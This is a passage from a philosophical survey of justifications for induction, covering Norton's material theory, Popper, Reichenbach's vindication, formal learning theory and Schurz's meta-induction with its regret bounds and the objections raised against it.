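Norton accepts that scientific support is often circular, but he thinks most of these circles are harmless. For example, historians know the ages of some ancient objects from written records. Scientists use these objects to calibrate radiocarbon dating, which estimates a sample's age from how much radioactive carbon is left in it. Historians, in turn, use radiocarbon dates to check their own. Each method supports the other, but the two sometimes disagree, and researchers then look for the mistake.

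This is an important difference from the rule-circular arguments for induction. The crystal gazer will never get a reason to distrust his ball by consulting it, but an archaeologist can find a piece of wood whose radiocarbon date conflicts with the inscription on it. Norton thinks a circle is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves something undetermined. Scientists routinely remove contradictions. If evidence could never settle some quantity, he thinks we are probably free to set its value by convention, as we choose units of measurement.

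Tricard also doubted that a claim can pass on support before it has any. If it can't, no claim in a circle could be the first to have support. Norton again points to the arch, in which each side holds up the other. The comparison is partly fair, since neither side of an arch has to stand before the other does. But an arch also needs firm ground, which in science is observation. On Norton's own view, observations support a theory only with the help of warranting facts, which are themselves part of the arch.

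### A second network

If support is mutual, two networks of claims might fit all our observations equally well and still contradict each other. Quine thought scientists always have some choice about which beliefs to change, but Norton thinks they have much less than Quine supposed. In his 2026 replies to another group of reviewers, Norton compares science to a web of cables that do not stretch, so that moving one part breaks others. For example, creationists who believe the Earth is young soon have to dispute the physics of radioactive decay, and then the evidence for the age of the universe.

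Norton also argues that rival sciences can't stay evenly matched for long. If they are rivals, they disagree about something that observation can settle. Whichever turns out to be right gains a fact, which warrants further inferences that lead to more facts, while the other falls further behind. He describes how this happened to dowsing, the practice of looking for water or metals with a forked stick. Believers and critics argued for about four centuries over whether and how it worked, and each success for the critics made the next one easier.

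This plausibly explains why we do not find two equally successful chemistries side by side. But suppose we replace each of our laws with one that agrees with it until *t* and differs afterwards. Our law that traces of chromium make emeralds green becomes the law that they make emeralds grue. The replacement laws support one another just as ours do, and every experiment so far fits both sets. Looking at a new emerald after *t* will settle the matter, but until then neither set can gain the small advantage that Norton's process needs. We can't settle it by convention either, because the emerald will be one colour or the other.

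Norton can say, as a reliabilist can, that the facts support our inductions if emeralds stay green, but this doesn't help anyone choose between the networks before *t*. If Titelbaum is right, observations alone can't decide between them.

One of the 2026 reviewers, Raphael Scholl, asked for more assurance that the circles in a mature science are harmless. Norton answered that no one person could check them all, but that scientists have done so together. He argued that anyone who found an arbitrary element in physics could become the next Einstein, so a science's long survival is powerful evidence that it has none. Survival is good evidence against mistakes that somebody could have exposed by now, but not against a mistake about what happens after *t*, which nobody could have exposed.

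Kelly describes a more traditional philosopher who would agree that most inductions in science rely on local facts but deny that they rest on local facts alone. For example, we trust *The Wall Street Journal* more than the *National Enquirer* because of local facts about the two papers, but this philosopher would say we learned those facts through a more general way of reasoning that has nothing to do with newspapers. Kelly cites Marc Lange, who collected cases from astronomy and the study of how species are distributed in which scientists with hardly any theory to guide them were right to extend the patterns they had observed to new cases. If Lange is correct, people can make good inductions where they know very few local facts.

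In *For universal rules, against induction*, Worrall (2010) also argues that Norton's local inductions involve general principles, and that the usual problems return when we ask what supports those principles. He would replace induction with a sophisticated form of hypothetico-deduction, in which scientists propose general theories and test what follows from them. But no test before *t* could distinguish our theory of emeralds from its grue-like rival, so Worrall needs some further reason to prefer ours.

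### Where do the hypotheses come from?

Scientists who begin with hypotheses have to choose which ones to try. Chemists considered whether water might be HO or H₂O, but not whether it might change from H₂O to HO in the year 2100.

Molly Kao, who also reviewed Norton's book, suggested that the familiar rules of induction may guide scientists to their hypotheses even if the rules do not justify the conclusions. For example, scientists might decide what to test by generalizing or by looking for the simplest explanation. Norton replied that he has taken no position on this, and that only historical studies can show what scientists do.

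He could accept Kao's suggestion without admitting that anything is justified a priori. A hypothesis that a chemist gets from a dream is no worse for its origin if later work supports it. This would be a good answer to the rationalist if later work could support only the right hypotheses. But the hypothesis that water will change its formula in 2100 would have passed every test that the formula H₂O has passed, as long as chemists adopted matching hypotheses about gases and heat.

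Norton might say that chemists had already learned from other substances that formulas do not change on particular dates. But they had learned only that formulas had not changed so far, which is equally true if all of them will change in 2100. Chemists ignored that possibility from the start, and not because of anything they had observed.

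## Can science go on without reason to think its conclusions probable?

Some philosophers accept that Hume was right and that observation gives us no reason to think water's formula is unlikely to change in 2100. They argue that scientists can manage without such a reason, either because science makes no inductions or because induction is the best policy even for someone who has no idea whether it will work.

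### Guesses and tests

Popper denied that science makes inductions. On his account, a scientist guesses a general law, deduces predictions from it, and tries to show that they are false. If all bismuth melts at 271 °C, then the next sample will. If it melts at 300 °C instead, the law is false, by the deductive rule called modus tollens (if *p* then *q*; not *q*; so not *p*). If it does melt at 271 °C, nothing follows about the rest of the world's bismuth. In Popper's view, even a thousand matching samples would not make the law probable. Henderson notes that this procedure is fully deductive, so the lack of a justification for induction matters much less to science if Popper is right.

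Popper's account does give a theorist a reason to drop some laws. If she wants a true law and accepts an experimental report that contradicts one candidate, she needs only logic to conclude that she should look for another. Logic shows that the law and the report can't both be true, but not which is false. The report also goes beyond what anyone observed, because calling a lump "bismuth" implies how it would behave in other tests. Popper knew this, and held that scientists decide to accept such reports and can reopen the decision if someone challenges it.

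Salmon objected in 1981 that people also use science to decide what to do. At any time, many theories are unrefuted, and some contradict each other. "Bread nourishes" and "bread nourishes until midnight tonight and is poisonous afterwards" are both consistent with every test so far. Someone planning tomorrow's breakfast has to rely on one or the other, and she has no deductive reason to choose the first.

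Refutation helps an engineer less than one might expect. If a sample of bismuth melted at 300 °C yesterday, then not all bismuth always melts at 271 °C, but all bismuth could still do so from tomorrow on. If she ignores the refuted law when she plans tomorrow's work, she is assuming that it will fail again.

Popper replied that we should act on the best *corroborated* theory, meaning the one that has best survived severe tests. A test is severe if the theory predicts something we would not otherwise expect. One of his favourite examples was Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that the sun bends starlight twice as much as Newton's theory suggested. Astronomers could have refuted it during the eclipse of 1919, but their measurements agreed with it.

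But Popper also insisted that a theory's corroboration is only a record of past tests, and that we can infer nothing from it about how the theory will do in future. If so, the person planning her breakfast has no more reason to trust a well-corroborated theory than a badly corroborated one. If past tests do give her a reason, she is using induction after all. In any case, the two theories about bread are equally corroborated, because they make the same predictions up to midnight and have passed the same tests. Popper's encouragement to propose bold theories doesn't favour the ordinary theory either, since the theory that bread is about to become poisonous is, if anything, bolder.

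### The operation and the net

Reichenbach agreed with Hume that we have no reason to think inductive conclusions probable, but he thought science depends on them. He therefore offered a *vindication* of induction, which defends a method as the best means to a goal without showing that its conclusions are probable. He compared us to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save her patient but knows that nothing else could. If she wants the patient to live, it makes sense to operate.

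The goal Reichenbach had in mind was to find the limit of a frequency. Suppose we keep throwing a die and recording the proportion of twos. The proportion has a limit *f* if, for any margin we choose, there is a throw after which it always stays within that margin of *f*. Reichenbach defended using the straight rule for this (the rule that Huemer accuses of contradicting itself), so that after *m* twos in *n* throws we estimate the limit as *m*/*n*. His argument was:

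- If the proportion has a limit, the straight rule's estimates will eventually come as close to it as we like, and stay there.
- If the proportion has no limit, no rule can find one.

So we lose nothing by using the straight rule, and if there is anything to find, we will find it. Reichenbach called the estimates "posits" and compared them to bets, since we act on them without a reason to think they are true.

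He also compared us to a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea. The man doesn't know whether there are any fish, but he will certainly catch none unless he casts his net. Henderson reports Lange's objection that this assumes we lose nothing by trying. If a false prediction about a drug could kill people, it might be better to make no prediction.

Even when trying is free, the argument is weaker than it seems. The first step follows from the definition of a limit, but a limit depends only on what happens eventually. The first million throws could show any proportion of twos, and the limit could still be anything from 0 to 1. So a rule can be certain to find the limit in the end whatever estimates it gives us now. To construct such a rule, we can add to the observed proportion a term that shrinks to zero:

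estimate = *m*/*n* + *c*ₙ, where *c*ₙ gets closer and closer to 0 as *n* grows

Because the extra term disappears, the new estimates have the same limit as the old ones. Suppose a third of the throws are twos, however long we go on. These three rules then all lead to the right answer:

| Number of throws | Straight rule | Straight rule plus 300/*n* | Straight rule minus 150/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
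| 600 | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.083 |
| 6,000 | 0.333 | 0.383 | 0.308 |
| 600,000 | 0.3333 | 0.3338 | 0.3331 |

There are infinitely many rules like these, and for any estimate we might make today, one of them gives it. Someone could even estimate 0.9 for the first million throws, whatever happened, and then switch to the straight rule. Reichenbach's vindication would apply equally to her method.

Reichenbach replied that the straight rule is easier to handle than its rivals and that it involves the smallest risk. The first point is true, but an easy rule need not be accurate. The second needs a reason to expect the observed proportion to be near its limit already, and Reichenbach had granted Hume that we have none.

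Even if we keep to the straight rule, Goodman's predicates cause the same trouble as they do for Russell's principle. After examining a thousand green emeralds, all before *t*, we would use the rule to estimate that all emeralds are green and also that all are grue. Later observations will eventually correct the mistaken estimate, but until *t* we cannot tell which one to act on.

### As few changes of mind as possible

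We can rule out many rivals to Reichenbach's method by requiring more than eventual success. Kevin Kelly (not the Kelly who criticised Norton) and Oliver Schulte work in formal learning theory, which studies how investigators can reach the truth quickly and with as few changes of mind as possible. According to Henderson, Schulte showed in 1999 that only the usual inductive method, with its preference for simpler hypotheses, meets this standard.

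An example about emeralds shows how the argument works. Suppose we know that newly found emeralds will either always be green or be green up to some date and blue from then on. Anna conjectures that they will always be green, and will change her mind only if a blue one turns up. Ben conjectures that they will be blue from 2100 on. If he is wrong, he will adopt Anna's view.

| What happens | Anna's changes of mind | Ben's changes of mind |
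|---|---|---|
| Emeralds are always green | 0 | 1 |
| They are blue from 2100 on | 1 | 0 |
| They are blue from 2150 on | 1 | 2 |

Anna will have to change her mind at most once, but Ben, like anyone else who bets on a particular date, may have to do so twice. Anna could have avoided some changes by making no conjecture, but then she would have been slower to reach the truth.

This gives us a reason to project "green" that has nothing to do with probability. It doesn't depend on our vocabulary either, since translating the table into "grue" and "bleen" would not change the numbers. But it depends on which possibilities we started with. Let *t* be the start of 2100, and suppose Ben is sure that emeralds are either always grue, or grue up to some date and bleen from then on. On his list, Anna's hypothesis is the one that involves a change on a particular date, because emeralds that are always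 green are grue up to 2100 and bleen afterwards. Ben can use the same argument to show that he will need at most one change of mind and that Anna may need two. If emeralds could change colour any number of times, neither of them could set a limit on their changes of mind in advance.

Daniel Steel argued in 2010 that formal learning theory solves the problem of induction, if the problem is why we should generalise at all. Howson disagreed. The theory doesn't show that Anna is right about the next emerald. If emeralds are blue from 2100 on, the hypothesis she held until then will have been wrong all along, even if she changes her mind only once.

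### Learning from other forecasters

Reichenbach also assumed that if frequencies have no limits, no method of prediction can succeed. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, considers this the most destructive flaw in Reichenbach's argument. If a lamp flashes red once, then green twice, red four times, green eight times, and so on, the proportion of red flashes swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict every flash. A clairvoyant could predict even a sequence with no pattern.

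Reichenbach answered that if a clairvoyant kept succeeding, we would notice her record and learn by induction to trust her. But Bakshi (2025) points out in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* that Reichenbach never showed that anyone could carry out this strategy. Since 2008, Gerhard Schurz has used theorems from machine learning to try to show that it can be done. He distinguishes *object-induction*, ordinary induction about things like rain or bismuth, from *meta-induction*, induction about how well different methods predict.

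Suppose that every day ten forecasters each give a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to rain. We count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and a forecaster's loss for the day is the distance between her forecast and the outcome. If she forecasts 0.8, her loss is 0.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it doesn't. The forecasters may include meteorologists, astrologers and a counterinductivist. A meta-inductivist sees all ten forecasts, and everyone's record, before she makes her own.

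She might simply copy whoever has done best so far, but this can go badly wrong. Suppose there are only two forecasters, who always disagree, and whichever of them she copies is wrong that day. They could each be right half the time while she was never right at all. Schurz therefore recommends a weighted average of all the forecasts. If a forecaster's total loss so far is *L*, her weight is

exp(−η*L*)

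where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, and η is a positive number that determines how heavily past losses count. If η is 0.136, for example, someone who has lost 10 points in all gets over 200 times as much weight as someone who has lost 50.

With *m* forecasters and a number of days *n* fixed in advance, the best choice for η is √(8 ln *m* / *n*). Whatever the weather does, the meta-inductivist's average daily loss will then exceed that of the best forecaster by at most

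√(ln *m* / 2*n*)

For ten forecasters and 1,000 days, this is √(ln 10 / 2,000), or about 0.034. So if the best forecaster loses 0.2 a day on average, the meta-inductivist loses at most 0.234.

The proof keeps track of the sum of all the weights. It starts at *m*, because everyone begins with a weight of 1. One can show that on a day when the meta-inductivist loses *ℓ*, the sum falls to at most exp(−η*ℓ* + η²/8) times its previous value. If her total loss after *n* days is *A*, the sum is therefore at most *m* × exp(−η*A* + *n*η²/8). But it can't be smaller than the weight of the best forecaster alone, which is exp(−η*B*) if that forecaster has lost *B* in all. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

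*A* − *B* ≤ (ln *m*)/η + *n*η/8

With the recommended η, the right-hand side equals √(*n* ln *m* / 2), and dividing by *n* gives the bound.

Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, lets η shrink over time instead of fixing the number of days beforehand. This gives a looser bound of 1.77 × √(ln *m* / *n*), or about 0.085 in the example. Both bounds approach zero as the number of days grows.

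For the theorem to hold, the meta-inductivist must know the others' forecasts in time to use them. Losses must have an upper limit, and the loss from an average of two forecasts must never be more than the average of their losses. The number of forecasters must also be limited, although *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) reports that new ones may join as long as their number grows more slowly than exponentially.

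She must also be free to give answers like 0.7. If she may say only "rain" or "no rain", she can say "rain" at random with a probability of 0.7. But the guarantee then covers only her expected loss, and it fails if the weather depends on what she chooses. Schurz prefers to imagine a team of meta-inductivists, about 70 per cent of whom say "rain", so that the guarantee applies to the team's average.

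The theorem shows only that the meta-inductivist can't do much worse than the best of the ten forecasters over the whole period, so if all ten predict badly, she may too.

### From the theorem to ordinary induction

We can prove the theorem without looking at the world, but we need experience to get from it to ordinary induction. Schurz argues that methods based on object-induction have so far done much better than astrology, prophecy and the like. They therefore get most of the weight, and a meta-inductivist will predict roughly what scientists predict. He claims that this avoids Hume's circle because, although we rely on induction's past success, our reason for being guided by it is a theorem and not another induction.

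This improves on Black's attempt to support induction by induction, because a counterinductivist can't copy it. If he gives the most weight to the forecasters who have done worst, he may end up following someone who is always wrong while someone else is always right, so he has no theorem like Schurz's.

But the theorem covers the whole period from the first day, and we want to know what to do next. Suppose an inductivist is right on each of the first 1,000 days and always wrong afterwards, while a counterinductivist is wrong on each of the first 1,000 days and always right afterwards. The meta-inductivist will go on trusting the inductivist until the two forecasters' total losses are nearly equal, which takes almost another 1,000 days. She will be wrong on nearly all of those days, but the guarantee will still hold, because by day 2,000 both forecasters will also have been wrong half the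 time. Schurz describes a version that also does nearly as well as strategies that switch between forecasters, provided the switches are rare enough. A meta-inductivist who used it could recover sooner, but she would still have to fail before she changed course.

Sterkenburg accepts much of Schurz's argument but thinks it justifies following object-induction only for now. Tomorrow's results may change the weights, so we have no general justification for induction as a method. He adds that the argument needs a very strong empirical claim about how much better science has done than its rivals.

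Schurz replies that all empirical support, including the support for any scientific theory, depends on the evidence so far. He admits that it is harder to get from predictions about the next event to generalisations. He proposes comparing methods on many different tasks, including predictions of distant events and predictions from the same observations in a different order. If the order makes no difference to the weighted forecasts, he thinks we may treat the events as exchangeable. To avoid waiting thousands of years for results, we can test methods on past events, such as ice ages, that nobody used in designing them.

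Schurz accepts that this supports generalisations only over periods for which we can test predictions. To conclude that salt will always dissolve in water, we have to infer a law of nature as the best explanation, and he says this kind of inference is harder to justify than induction. The tests have another limit that he doesn't discuss. Every period on which we can test a method has already ended, so we can't use the tests to find out whether a method that worked over those periods will work over one that ends next year.

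Henderson (2023) made a more basic objection, that Schurz has not justified object-induction even for the next prediction. The theorem is about meta-induction, and object-induction is a different method that happens, at present, to give similar answers. Someone who predicts by tossing a coin may happen to agree with a careful scientist, but that doesn't justify tossing coins. The justification would carry over only if we had a good reason to expect the two methods to agree, and Henderson found none. In *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, Schurz (2023) agreed that the condition she criticised is too strong to be plausible, but replied that a much weaker one is enough for his argument.

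Henderson's example shows that agreement alone can't justify a method. But someone who only wants to know what to predict could avoid this dispute by using meta-induction directly. She would then act much as an inductivist does, whether or not she was entitled to call object-induction justified.

### Better than what?

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, questions whether Schurz's guarantee gives us a reason to use meta-induction at all. His no-free-lunch theorem states that no method of prediction does better than any other on average over all possible situations. An example shows that this theorem and Schurz's can both be true, though they may seem to contradict each other.

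Suppose that rain each day is as random as a fair coin toss, and that ten forecasters say "rain" or "no rain" independently of one another. Everyone, including the meta-inductivist, can expect to lose half a point a day. After 1,000 days, though, the luckiest of the ten will typically have been right about 52.4 per cent of the time. The meta-inductivist will be about 0.024 a day behind that forecaster on average, which is within the guaranteed 0.034, but she will have predicted no better than someone who said 0.5 every day.

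Wolpert explains that Schurz's theorem compares methods in each situation, whereas his own compares their averages over all situations. One method may do slightly worse than another in many situations and much better in a few. He thinks that, on the most common version of Bayesian decision theory, this gives us no reason to prefer either method. He adds that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and don't reconsider them after every observation, so Schurz's theorem offers little support for what they do.

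Like Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Schurz objects that Wolpert's averages treat all sequences of events as equally probable. Wolpert had tried to avoid this assumption by averaging over all possible priors, but Schurz replies that weighting all priors equally brings it back. He also thinks it unreasonable to assign zero probability to the kinds of world in which intelligent methods can succeed.

Schurz and Wolpert disagree partly about what makes a method good. One standard is how far the method can fall behind the best available forecaster, and Schurz has proved that his method limits this in every situation. Another is whether we can expect the method to make fewer mistakes than guessing. That requires an opinion about which situations are likely, which his theorem doesn't provide.

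### Who is in the pool?

Schurz's argument also depends on which methods the meta-inductivist considers. Bakshi points out that for any inductive method we can describe others that have agreed with it so far and will disagree later. Suppose the meta-inductivist's pool contains one method that always predicts green emeralds and nine that predict green emeralds before *t* and blue ones afterwards. All ten have the same record at *t*, so she weights them equally, and her forecast for the next emerald being blue is 0.9. If nine methods had predicted green and one had predicted blue, it would have been 0.1.

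One of Schurz's answers is that his claim about induction's record is about methods people have actually used, and nobody would use methods like these. But he agrees that they are a serious problem in theory, since we could add them to the pool and work out what their records would have been.

Tomoji Shogenji suggested that if we include one such method, we should include one for every possible date of the change. Only one of these methods would start to predict blue on any given day, so the rest would outvote it. Schurz replies that we would also have to include methods that switch more than once. If we allow any number of switches, as many methods predict blue for the next emerald as predict green.

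A pool that large would also make the guarantee worthless. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer "green" or "blue" 1,000 times. If the pool contained a method for each, the bound would be √(1,000 × ln 2 / 2,000), or about 0.59. The meta-inductivist could get a better bound by saying 0.5 every time, since she would then never be more than 0.5 behind anyone.

So she has to leave most methods out. Schurz points out that people can consider only finitely many, but that doesn't determine which ones to include. According to Bakshi, Schurz has also proposed excluding grue-like methods because they take longer to describe. Bakshi objects that anyone who ignores complicated methods assumes that none of them will turn out to be right, which is itself an inductive assumption.

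Schurz's version for switching strategies doesn't settle the matter either. It lets the meta-inductivist keep only a few basic methods in the pool and still do nearly as well as anyone who occasionally switches between them. But someone who took projecting "grue" as a basic method would count our continuing to predict green after *t* as a switch.

The starting weights raise the same question, because they act as a prior. Sterkenburg presents the theory behind meta-induction as a generalisation of Bayesian prediction, and in one case the two are the same. If η is 1 and a forecaster loses −ln *p* for giving the actual outcome probability *p*, each new outcome multiplies her weight by *p*. Conditionalisation changes the odds between hypotheses in the same way.

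### Does any of this need more than logic and mathematics?

Popper's procedure uses deductive logic, and the other defences rely on the definition of a limit or on mathematical theorems. An empiricist can accept all of these as analytic. Schurz has since built a general theory of knowledge whose only basic beliefs are analytic truths and some introspective beliefs (Pettigrew 2024, *Gerhard Schurz's Optimality Justifications*).

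We still need a principle to take us from a theorem about a method to advice about what to do. One candidate is that a rational person uses the best available means to her ends. This may be part of what we mean by "rational", in which case it is analytic too. But to apply it we have to decide what counts as best. Schurz judges a method by how far it can fall behind its rivals, while others might judge it by how well we can expect it to do. An empiricist can reasonably say that this is a choice about what we want, not a claim about the world.

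Schurz wants his argument to cover beliefs as well as actions. He argues that if we must act on some set of probabilities, and meta-induction recommends one set as the best available, it is rational to adopt those probabilities as our credences. Otherwise our beliefs would conflict with the ones we show in our actions. He notes that this principle is analytic if our credences are the degrees of belief we act on. But if we understand credences this way, someone can have a credence of 0.9 in rain, and bet accordingly, without any reason to think that rain is probable.

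An empiricist who accepts this can use meta-induction without any synthetic a priori principle, as long as she treats her pool of methods as a starting point that needs no justification. But then she can't criticise someone whose pool consists mostly of grue-like methods. If she thinks her own pool is better, she needs a reason, and she can't get one from the methods' records, because the records are the same.
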